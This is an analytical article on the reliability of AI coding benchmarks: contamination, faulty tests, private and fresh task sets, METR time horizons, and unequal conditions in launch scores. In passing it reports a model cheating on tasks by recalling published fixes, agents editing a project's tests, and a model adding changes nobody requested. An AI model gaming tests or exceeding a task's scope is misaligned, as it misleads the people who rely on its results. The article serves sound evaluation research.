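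The same check and the experiments Liang and colleagues used to look for memorized files and code in SWE-bench Verified could both be run on V2. Scale AI's held-out set would help less, because its tasks also come from public projects and models may have memorized those fixes too. The commercial set is better suited because its code was never public, but the V2 repair did not include it, so its tests may still have the kinds of faults the team found in the public set.

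## Recent, private and newly written tasks

SWE-Bench Pro V2 doesn't stop a model from remembering a fix. To address this, some benchmark builders collect issues reported after the models finished training, some have engineers write tasks whose solutions nobody has published, and some license private code from companies. All three approaches make it less likely that a model has seen the answer. They also change how hard the tasks are, how many there are and how the grading works, so a lower score on new tasks doesn't prove that the old scores came from memory.

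### Issues newer than the training data

LiveCodeBench dates its contest problems, and *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) does the same for repository tasks. Its automated pipeline continuously turns GitHub issues and their fixes into tasks. The pipeline has produced more than 21,000 Python tasks for reinforcement learning and regularly supplies new ones for testing. SWE-bench-Live also collects recent issues.

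Each round of SWE-rebench tests models on a few dozen new tasks. The news site AI-Radar gives the results for January 2026, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* update gives those for February. Five models appear in both:

| Model | January, 48 tasks | February, 57 tasks | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7% | 65.3% | +13.6 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium) | 51.0% | 64.4% | +13.4 |
| GLM-5 | 42.1% | 62.8% | +20.7 |
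| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6% | 54.6% | +15.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 40.0% | 54.4% | +14.4 |

The models were the same in both months, so the increases of 13 to 21 points must come from the tasks, the test conditions and chance. According to the website AI Productivity, the February round replaced a limit of 80 steps with a limit on the amount of text and removed worked demonstrations from the prompt. These figures don't separate the effect of the looser limit from that of easier tasks. Scores are therefore not comparable across rounds and are useful mainly for comparing models within the same round.

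AI Productivity reports that several models scoring about 80% on SWE-bench Verified are nearly six points apart on SWE-rebench, and treats the gap as a sign of how some of them got their earlier scores. But a SWE-rebench score of 65% on 57 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily produce such a gap. The models' SWE-bench Verified scores may also be close together because the benchmark's faulty tasks limit them all.

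The pipeline also takes its tests from pull requests, as SWE-bench did, so fresh tasks can have the same grading faults as old ones.

### Comparing two drops

Suppose model A scores 80% on a set of old tasks and 60% on a set of new ones. It may have remembered some of the old fixes, or the new tasks may be harder. A second model, B, can help to separate the two explanations if its training data ends before either set existed. B can't have seen any of the fixes, so if it falls from 50% to 38%, memory did not cause the drop. If the harder tasks also cost A 12 points, the rest of A's drop is an estimate of what its familiarity with the old tasks was worth:

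(80 − 60) − (50 − 38) = 20 − 12 = 8 points

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It depends on knowing how far A would have fallen without any leak, and there is more than one reasonable way to work that out from B's results:

| Effect of the harder tasks on both models | A's expected score on new tasks | Points left to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Both lose the same number of points | 68.0% | 8.0 |
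| Both lose the same share of their score | 60.8% | 0.8 |
| Both models' odds of success fall by the same factor | 71.0% | 11.0 |

The last row uses odds, which are the share of tasks solved divided by the share failed. B's odds fall from 1 to 0.61. A's odds on the old tasks are 80/20, or 4, and the same proportional reduction brings them to 2.45, a score of 71%.

The same four scores can give an estimate anywhere from less than 1 point to 11. The estimates disagree because B is so much weaker than A. If B had fallen from 78% to 66%, all three assumptions would give estimates between 7.7 and 8.7 points. Researchers should therefore choose a comparison model that scores about as well as the model under suspicion. Such a model is hard to find, because models with early cutoffs are usually weaker.

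The method also requires that B was not trained on the old tasks after its stated cutoff, for instance in post-training, and that A was not trained on the new ones. Both sets must be run with the same settings and have equally sound tests. Even then, something other than leakage may explain the 8 points. If A had trained on thousands of other issues from the projects in the old set, it would have an advantage on those projects that it would lose on new ones, even if it had never trained on a test item. Taking the new tasks from the same projects, as Liang and colleagues did in their file-naming test, reduces this problem.

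Chance adds further uncertainty to the estimate. Suppose the old set has 500 tasks and the new one 57, and the paired standard error of a difference is again about as large as that of a single score. The estimate of 8 points then has a standard error of 6.7 and a 95% interval from about −5 to 21. With 500 new tasks, the interval would be about 2 to 14. SWE-rebench's results show how easily a false signal can arise. Between January and February, GLM-5 gained 7 points more than Claude Opus 4.6, a difference nearly as large as the supposed leak in the example. Leaks can hardly explain it, because the tasks were recent in both months.

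Badertdinov and colleagues compared models' results on fresh tasks with their scores on SWE-bench Verified and concluded that contamination might have inflated some of the older scores. They were right to hedge, because a drop in scores between two sets of tasks doesn't establish the cause.

### Tasks written by engineers

Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark has 113 original tasks in 91 projects. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, nobody has merged the solutions into the projects, so a model can't have read them there. Hand-written programs grade the work by checking how the software behaves, and every model works with a single command-line tool.

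Datacurve found almost no grading errors in DeepSWE in the same audit that found so many in SWE-Bench Pro, VentureBeat reports. But DeepSWE is Datacurve's own product, and the company hoped it would replace SWE-Bench Pro. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since switched from SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE in its overall rankings, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, so developers now have a reason to train for DeepSWE. In October 2026, four models already scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on it.

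ExpertCrowd-SWE comes from Toptal, a company that supplies freelance engineers. Its 100 tasks cover 87 open-source projects and 11 programming languages. For each task, an engineer who knows the project writes a request, typically about 150 words long, and solves it. The typical solution changes 471 lines. The engineers may not use a bug that someone has already fixed in public or let an AI supply the idea or the solution. Toptal also compared the tasks with nearly 500,000 items from 93 public datasets, partly by meaning, and found no duplicates.

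The grading gives partial credit. Each task has a list of criteria, ten in the typical case, with weights that add up to 1. Nearly all are automatic checks of the software's behavior. Two further rules reflect what a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, would refuse to overlook:

- If a change fails a "blocker", an essential requirement, its score can't exceed a cap such as 0.60. A change that earns 0.85 on the criteria but fails the blocker gets 0.60.
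- If a change fails a "gate", it gets zero. One gate requires that the agent leave the project's own tests alone.

Before releasing a task, the team checked that the reference solution scored 1 and that an untouched copy of the project scored 0. They also confirmed that a different correct solution would pass for 35 tasks and that a cheating one would fail for 30. The original SWE-bench also ran its tests before and after the reference fix, but it didn't try them on other correct solutions or on cheating ones. Trying other correct solutions could have exposed some of the tests that OpenAI later found too strict.

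Seven models attempted each task five times:

| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit | Tasks fully solved at least once | Tasks fully solved all five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% | 5 | 0 |
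| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% | 9 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% | 4 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5's average of 67.3% includes partial credit. It finished only about a quarter of its attempts and got part of the way in most of the others. The better choice between the two leaders depends on the use. Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved more tasks at least once, which suits someone who can run several attempts and pick the best. GPT-6 Astra more often solved a task on every attempt.

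The 3.6-point gap between them could be chance, as the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to 9.7. The gap also depends on how the team handled unfinished runs. It discarded and repeated any run that reached the limit on steps or output, which happened 27 times with Claude Opus 5.5 and never with GPT-6 Astra. If those runs had counted as zeros alongside the others, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored roughly 64%, level with GPT-6 Astra. Scoring them as zeros may be too harsh, since an unfinished change can still earn partial credit, but a customer would have paid for those runs too.

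The scores are low partly because Toptal selected tasks that are difficult for current frontier models, so they are a poor measure of how often these models succeed at everyday work. They are better suited to comparing models, though the 100 tasks come from only 17 engineers and may reflect their habits. Only the changes are new; the projects themselves are public, and models have probably trained on most of their code.

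### Code from private companies

With private code, the project is unfamiliar too. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from codebases the company licensed from other businesses. In one, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service based on the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Certain customers are always exempt. The agent has to find out how the existing code handles all this and report each settled sale to the tax service.

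Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted each task eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code solved 38.8%, GPT-6 Astra in Codex solved 33.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 16.2%. The same three models had solved between 95% and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

This large drop shouldn't be attributed to memorized fixes, because the Real-SWE tasks are probably much harder. They give fewer details, involve several services at once and depend on the rules of a particular business. No model with an earlier cutoff has scores on both tests, so the drops can't be compared even roughly.

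With only ten tasks, the score is also very imprecise. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 31 of 80 attempts. If all 80 were independent, the standard error would be 5.4 points. But attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, there would be only ten independent results, and the standard error would be 15.4 points. The 95% margin is therefore between 11 and 30 points either way. The four-attempt lead over GPT-6 Astra is too small to show which model is better, and even the gap between first and last place is uncertain.

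Specific Labs may also benefit from low scores, which suggest that developers need the kind of private code it licenses. This doesn't make the results wrong, but outsiders can't inspect the codebases, so they have to trust the company's statement that the instructions either include whatever the grader requires or let an agent reasonably discover it.

### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

New tasks help with leaks, but a program can pass its tests and still be poor work. In *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, Wu and colleagues call a patch "plausible" if it passes a given set of tests and "correct" only if it does what it should in all the situations it's meant for. They also distinguish contamination from overfitting to tests, where a patch satisfies the checks but little else. A new task prevents contamination but not overfitting.

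For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the nonprofit METR recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks and decided whether they would merge each one or ask for changes. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the patches. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

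Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR also mixed in 47 gold patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treated that rate as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

On average, the models' adjusted merge rate was 24.2 points below their test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after allowing for noise in the reviews. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

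The size of the gap depends heavily on the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. METR's interval leaves out this uncertainty. The gap would be about 17 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 if it were 81%. Maintainers may also have recognized some of the old gold patches, which would have made the 68% too high and the gap too large. But the gap remains substantial at any plausible value, and it appeared in all three projects.

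METR notes that the comparison between people and models isn't fair, because the models had one attempt and no chance to respond to a reviewer. A developer would normally get comments and fix the problems. The study shows what a test score leaves out, but not what the models could have achieved with feedback.

Tests accepted 60 of Claude 4 Opus's patches and 61 of GPT-5's, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code quality considerably worse. METR also found some signs that merge rates were rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. The evidence is weak, because the standard error was 5.5 points and the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release.

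In the same study, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that the tests had rejected, covering 27 tasks, and found valid patches for only one of those tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, however, found faults in more than half of the 138 tasks it reviewed. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI reviewed only tasks that a strong model kept failing, and because a patch for a badly tested task may still be wrong.

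Newer benchmarks are designed to include such judgments in the score. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks, half of them private, with instructions that read like messages from a colleague. Since these instructions don't specify function names, an AI agent adapts the tests to each submitted solution, following procedures from experts. The company reports one score for working solutions and a lower one for solutions that also fit the project's practices. According to Snorkel AI, Claude Opus 5.5 gets 61.8% on the first and 39.3% on the second, and GPT-6 Astra gets 60% and 36.8%. More than a third of each model's working solutions therefore didn't fit the project's practices. Adapting the tests avoids rejecting a solution for its function names, but two models may not face exactly the same test.

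### Rubrics and their judges

A rubric is a checklist of yes-or-no questions about an answer, and it can cover things that no test can check. *SWE Atlas*, from Scale AI, uses rubrics for all three of its task groups, with a language model as the judge, and adds automatic checks where possible. In the test-writing tasks, the agent's tests must pass on the working code and fail when the grader replaces the code under test with a stub that does nothing. The judge also checks whether the tests cover every case listed in the rubric.

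The rubrics make the most difference for refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing its behavior. On tests alone, every model would have passed 60% to 80% of these tasks, but the mandatory rubric items lowered the scores by about 15 to 40 points. The models often left the old code alongside the new, or only partly removed duplication. Tests can't detect this because the leftover code doesn't change how the program behaves.

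One question asks why an email service sometimes sends a reply to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 started the service, created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four replies and showed how they went to the wrong user. It did not test what happens when no contact matches, which was a mandatory item, so it received no credit, though some readers would call the answer excellent but incomplete.

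Such strictness has a large effect when a task has many items. If a model satisfies each of ten mandatory items 95% of the time, and the items are independent, it passes the whole task only 60% of the time. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way, so a judge that wrongly rejects 2% of good items would fail 18% of perfect ten-item answers. To limit errors in the rubrics, three experts reviewed every task, and the team dropped items that two of them found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. ExpertCrowd-SWE relies less on AI judges, giving AI-judged criteria less than 1% of the total weight.

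GPT-5.4 in Codex scored highest on SWE Atlas, with 43.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, with 41.9%. Each solved only about 29% of the tasks in every one of three attempts. Because the projects are open source, the team also compared the submissions for refactoring and test writing with the reference solutions. It found no clear evidence of memorized answers, but this check, like Anthropic's on SWE-Bench Pro, can detect only answers that resemble the reference.

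### Secret tasks can still lose their value

OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks only because it could read them, and nobody outside Scale AI can do the same for the commercial set. Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail, which should include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. The owner of a private benchmark can publish most of this, but readers can't check it themselves.

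A benchmark can compromise by publishing only some of its tasks. ExpertCrowd-SWE has released 24 and kept 76 private. If a future model does much better on the released tasks, its developers may have trained it on them. With so few tasks, though, an advantage smaller than about 11 points could be luck. That is the 95% margin of error for the difference between the two groups, estimated from the spread in Claude Opus 5.5's results.

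Private tasks can also leak when they are used. To test a commercial model, the tester has to send the instructions and code to the developer's servers. A contract may forbid the developer to train on them, but outsiders can't verify compliance. A developer that sees its score after every attempt can also pick the checkpoint that scores best, and so fit the model to the hidden tasks without anyone reading them.

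A developer can prepare for tasks it has never seen if it knows what kind they are. *How to game the METR plot* makes this argument about METR's tests, which measure the length of tasks that AI models can complete. A paper had described every task in one of the collections METR used, and many of the tasks in it that take people a few hours came from cybersecurity contests. Training on other such contests would probably raise a model's result even if none of the test tasks had leaked. Kimi K2.7 Code likewise gained 12 points on DeepSWE after Surge AI trained it on other expert-written tasks.

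### Longer tasks from METR

METR's measurements also provide some of the best evidence that recent progress is real. To make results on very different tasks comparable, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures, which can be written as

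P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human needs, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It describes the difficulty of the work, not how long the model runs. With a horizon of 27 hours and an invented b of 0.8, a model would complete about 85% of three-hour tasks. Its success rate would fall to 80% on tasks of about five hours, so its horizon for fairly reliable work is much shorter than 27 hours.

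The approach needs tasks long enough to challenge the models. In January METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much harder ones in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best model in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

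Memorization probably doesn't explain success on new tasks of this length, because a model can't have memorized a solution that did not exist when it was trained. A day's work also involves many decisions, and a memorized function name or two-line fix would help with very few of them. Training on the same type of task could still explain the success, since developers use reinforcement learning most where software can check the result, as it can for these tasks.

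Progress seems weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gains aren't limited to work that software can grade.

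Task length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 models on the 228 earlier tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If this pattern continues in the new, longer tasks, the recent gains, which lie well above 30 minutes, are more meaningful than some of the early ones.

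A more serious objection is that people's daily work doesn't resemble these tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the error may come from the extrapolations, which rely on a general index of model ability, and not from METR's measurements. The companies' projects also have unclear goals and years of accumulated context, which self-contained tasks lack. Given the size of the gap, it is unsafe to infer that a model with a 27-hour horizon can take over a 27-hour assignment at work. The gap is much weaker evidence against the improvement itself, since newer models did better than older ones on tasks that none of them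 had seen.

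## Coding scores in model launches

Most people see benchmark scores in product announcements. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that outside benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. In the first week of September 2026, four developers released models and published a score for each on DeepSWE, Datacurve's set of 113 original tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1% and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 75.4%. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) points out that these scores did not come from one experiment, although they look like a leaderboard.

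### Two scores on the same benchmark

A difference between two scores is hard to attribute to the models unless they attempted the same tasks under the same conditions. For Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the table compares the details in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) with those on the launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*:

| Condition | Claude Fable 5.1 (67.4%) | GPT-6 Astra (74.1%) |
|---|---|---|
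| Task version | DeepSWE v1.1 | DeepSWE v1.1 |
| Scaffold | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reasoning effort | Maximum | Whichever setting scored highest |
| Attempts | Average of five runs | Not stated |
| Time limit | Not stated | Not stated |
| Network access | Not stated | Not stated |
| Excluded tasks | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Only the task version clearly matches. Both companies may have used Datacurve's standard setup, which would settle several other rows, but neither mentions it.

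The two companies handled reasoning effort differently, and more effort doesn't always help. On Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, which fails any change to a file outside the task's scope, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. Anthropic reports that at higher settings the model sometimes added small changes that nobody had requested. Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 failed some DeepSWE tasks because it added behavior the hidden tests didn't allow for, such as checking inputs and raising errors. If its DeepSWE score also peaks below maximum effort, OpenAI's rule would have given it a higher score.

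OpenAI's rule has the same weakness as choosing a checkpoint by its score, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. With three equally good effort settings and a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the highest score would be about 1.7 points too high on average.

The 6.7-point gap between the two models equals between seven and eight of the 113 tasks. If both scores came from single runs and were independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 12 points. Comparing the results task by task would probably narrow it to about 8, and Anthropic's averaging over five runs would narrow it a little further. These scores are therefore weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra is better at programming, even if all the undisclosed conditions matched.

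The two companies disclosed more about FrontierCode. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.5% on the larger version and Fable 5.1 scored 63.6%. OpenAI says in a footnote that it gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated cleanup, follow the project's conventions and produce "clean, mergeable code". Anthropic found that a similar instruction reduced Fable 5.1's unrequested changes, but it published a score obtained without the instruction. Astra's 0.9-point lead could easily come from this difference. OpenAI says that the wording resembles the instructions Codex already gives the model and that it did not tune the prompt for the test, so the score may still be a fair guide for Codex users.

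### How much the conditions can change

The task version alone can change a score substantially. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 scored 81.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, while the same model scored 99.1% on the repaired V2.

In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild an existing program. Anthropic left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program failed too many of the hidden tests, and it removed the six-hour time limit. Fable 5.1 then scored 87.6%, but this is the share of hidden tests passed, so it can't be compared with the benchmark's earlier result that no model had fully solved a single task. Anthropic disclosed all of this, and dropping tasks that the original program fails is sensible. Still, a reader who saw only the two headline figures would badly overestimate the progress.

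Safeguards can also affect a coding score. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer restrictions on biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 command-line tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, a difference of about twice its standard error. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.9%, between the two.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how safeguards complicated outside tests of the earlier Fable 5. When a safeguard flagged a prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, an older model answered instead, and only a separate log recorded the switch. Through Anthropic's API, the same prompt produced a refusal, and the tester could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to the older model. Two testers could therefore publish different scores for Fable 5 without either making a mistake.

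### Where the rivals' scores come from

Launch tables usually combine a developer's own results with scores from other sources. According to Marie, Google and Meta both took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from Datacurve's leaderboard, and OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 exactly matches Anthropic's. Marie has no objection to reusing a published score if the conditions are the same, but a developer can look for the best settings for its own new model while using older or lower-effort results for competitors.

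For the first Muse Spark, Meta tried to limit this bias. According to its *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, Meta tested some rival models itself and reported the higher of its own result and the rival's published one. For coding benchmarks, however, it generally relied on published scores.

Companies may run the same benchmark under different conditions. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* lists Claude Opus 5 at 50.3%, slightly ahead of Muse Spark at 49.6%. Anthropic lists Opus 5 at 26.9%. Comparing Meta's score for Muse Spark with Anthropic's score for Opus 5 would make Muse Spark look almost twice as good.

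Test conditions can differ even between two versions of one company's model. Muse Spark 1.2 scored 55.0% on DeepSWE and version 1.3 scored 75.4%, but Meta tested the older version at its "xhigh" setting and the newer one at "max". The 20-point gain therefore includes any benefit from extra reasoning. According to Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026), Muse Spark 1.3 had no entry on DeepSWE's public leaderboard on September 4, two days after its release. The highest of the four launch scores was thus Meta's own measurement.

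*SWE Atlas* ran models three times in their developers' own scaffolds, then ran several of them again in one shared scaffold. GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.6 points in the developers' scaffolds and trailed by 0.9 in the shared one. Both differences are within the margin of error, so the two models were about equally good on these tasks. Launch tables seldom give readers enough information to reach that conclusion.

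### Footnotes about memory

Developers know that their models have memorized some of the public tasks, and some now mention it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) puts an asterisk on the SWE-Bench Pro scores, which were 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. In the note, as Ganhotra quotes it, OpenAI says that "labs have noted evidence of memorization". The quoted text includes no model names and no estimate of the effect. A reader might discount Claude's lead because of it, but it is not evidence that GPT-5.5 had memorized less.

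Anthropic went further with Opus 4.7. In a footnote, it acknowledged that "memorization screens flag a subset of problems" on three versions of SWE-bench, and said that the improvement over Opus 4.6 holds when those problems are excluded. This is useful evidence about Anthropic's progress, but much less useful for comparing Claude with GPT-5.5, because the footnote doesn't list the flagged problems or give the score without them.

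A lead over a model's predecessor can survive such a screen even if memory inflates its lead over a rival. Suppose the screen removes 73 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks. The first column of results comes from the developers' published scores, and the rest of the example is invented:

| Model | All 731 tasks | Removed tasks solved | Remaining 658 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.3% | 70 | 60.8% |
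| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 66 | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 45 | 58.2% |

The lead over Opus 4.6 rises slightly, from 10.9 points to 11.6, because both Claude models had memorized nearly the same fixes. The lead over GPT-5.5 falls from 5.7 points to 2.6. Anthropic would correctly conclude from its check that its improvement over Opus 4.6 held, but the check would not show a customer choosing between Claude and GPT-5.5 that the lead over GPT-5.5 had shrunk.

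The screen can also miss memorization that leaves no trace in the patch, such as knowing which file to edit, and it can flag a short fix that a good programmer would write the same way. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the analysis at every level of suspicion, which made the result less dependent on any one cutoff. According to *Section 6*, the model kept its lead throughout.

Outside testers sometimes find more memorization than a brief footnote suggests. The security company Endor Labs tested whether Fable 5 could write working, secure code and confirmed cheating on 38 of 200 tasks (19%). In nearly all of these cases, the model recalled published fixes, which Endor Labs notes that prompt instructions can't prevent. The 19% rate can't be applied to SWE-Bench Pro, which has different tasks, but it shows that memorization was still a practical problem in 2026.

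A developer can also drop a compromised benchmark. Anthropic left MMMU-Pro, a test with images, out of its Mythos Preview results because it could not resolve the contamination. But it still reported SWE-Bench Pro for Fable 5.1 in September, two months after OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of that benchmark. The Fable 5.1 system card's section on SWE-Bench Pro does not mention a memorization screen. OpenAI's coding table for GPT-6 Astra omits the benchmark.

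### Benchmarks that only the developer can see

Developers increasingly report results on tests they built themselves. OpenAI introduced one such test, Expert-SWE, with GPT-5.5 and estimates that the median task would take a person 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 68.5%. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5* points out that there are no scores for other companies' models.

A company that builds its own test can keep the tasks unpublished, so that models can't pick up the answers from the web, and can choose work that its customers do. Cursor, which makes a code editor, draws CursorBench from its own staff's work and its users' requests. It runs models in the scaffold that its customers use and measures cost as well as score. Anthropic cites Cursor's finding that Fable 5.1 at medium effort scored 68.0% for $3.53 per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 67.2% for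 $5.69. These results are more useful to someone who works in Cursor than either model's score on old Django issues.

The main objection is that outsiders can't check the result. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about how it chose or reviewed the Expert-SWE tasks. Even knowing the number of tasks would help. With 100 tasks, a score of 73% would have a standard error of 4.4 points, so GPT-5.5's 4.6-point gain could be luck. With 1,000, the standard error would be 1.4 points and the gain would almost certainly be real, at least on that benchmark.

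A team can also fit its models to a private benchmark, since it can still choose data and checkpoints by their internal scores. It may even fit them more closely to an internal test than to a public one, because it runs the internal test more often. Cursor has a further conflict of interest because it also develops models, and it led with CursorBench scores when it launched its own Composer 2.5. It could train Composer on requests much like those in the benchmark. This concern is weaker for Fable 5.1, since Cursor ran that test itself and has no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

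A company can also change which internal results it publishes. The coding table for GPT-6 Astra had no Expert-SWE row, so readers couldn't follow that score from one model to the next. It had a row for "Internal Database Migration Tasks" instead, with GPT-6 Astra at 63.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol at 42.7% and Fable 5.1 at 57.8%. Including a rival's model was an improvement, but outsiders still can't tell whether the tasks or settings favor OpenAI.

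Internal tests are easier to trust when the claim is modest. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic used an internal test to show how the score and the amount of text generated change with the effort setting, and warned that the results might not represent interactive coding. Customers can use these results to choose a setting without having to believe that Claude is better than a competitor.

### What an audit trail would contain

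The audit trail that Ganhotra wants for every leaderboard, and for internal benchmarks too, would accompany the score and have five parts:

- The results of human review, including how reviewers checked the tasks and which ones they removed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro would fall short here, because it left out the verdicts on individual tasks.
- The hidden requirements of the tests. For SWE-bench Verified, these would include the function name `get_annotation`.
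- The steps taken against leakage. Network restrictions and memorization screens would both belong here.
- The uncertainty that remains. Anthropic already gives standard errors for Terminal-Bench 4.0, along with the scaffold and the number of attempts.
- A second score if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest. For Opus 4.7, this would be its score without the flagged problems.

The September launches suggest adding test conditions as a sixth part, because even a perfectly audited benchmark gives misleading comparisons if one model had a better scaffold or a helpful extra instruction.

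Developers can disclose the scaffold, effort setting and time limit in a few lines. Reviewing tasks takes much more work (engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks for SWE-Bench Pro V2), but the benchmark's owner has to do it only once and every developer benefits. A second score on only the clean tasks is easy to calculate. It helps with comparisons only if everyone removes the same tasks, so the benchmark's owner, not each developer, should define the clean subset.

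Leakage is the most serious drawback of publishing a list that pairs each task with its hidden requirement. A model trained on the list would have the information that the issue leaves out, so it could pass an unfair test and score higher without being any better at programming. Publishing full trajectories carries a similar risk, since the successful ones contain working solutions.

Most of this risk comes from the explanations. Without them, anyone could still recalculate the scores and compare models task by task, using a list of task numbers marked "sound" or "broken" and each model's passes and failures. The benchmark's owner could withhold the explanations until it retires the benchmark. Publishing them for SWE-bench Verified would add little risk, because its fixes are already public and OpenAI no longer uses it.

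The tasks in an internal benchmark may contain customers' private code, so the developer may not be able to publish them. It could still publish the number of tasks, their sources, the error rate found in review and the test conditions. An outside auditor could read the tasks under a confidentiality agreement and confirm these facts. Readers would then have to trust the auditor, which is better than trusting a company's judgment of its own product.

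### When a low score is the dangerous one

A buyer who relies on a misleading score may choose the wrong model. The consequences can be worse when a developer uses benchmark results to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI does this under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling models that could enable severe harm. It rated GPT-5.5's cybersecurity abilities as High, the level below Critical. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical, and OpenAI strengthened its protections and trained the public version to refuse advanced requests, such as writing code that exploits a security flaw.

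Astra's cybersecurity tests are also programming tests, and they show that a score can be too high or too low. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, OpenAI reports 100% for Astra and 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI worried that these older flaws were in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores, so it built a new set from 20 flaws found between June and August 2026. On that set, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

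The drop doesn't measure how much the models had remembered, since the new flaws may be harder and some may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Another reason Sol's score was too low is that the benchmark stopped each attempt after 300 turns, a limit real customers wouldn't face. Sol reached 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits. If a safety rule had set a threshold of 10% on this test, the turn limit alone would have wrongly put Sol below it.

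Unfair tests can hide an ability in the same way. When scores on SWE-bench Verified leveled off, many of the unsolved tasks had faulty tests. A safety team that took the plateau as a limit of the models' ability could have underestimated how soon models would be able to do long programming jobs without supervision.

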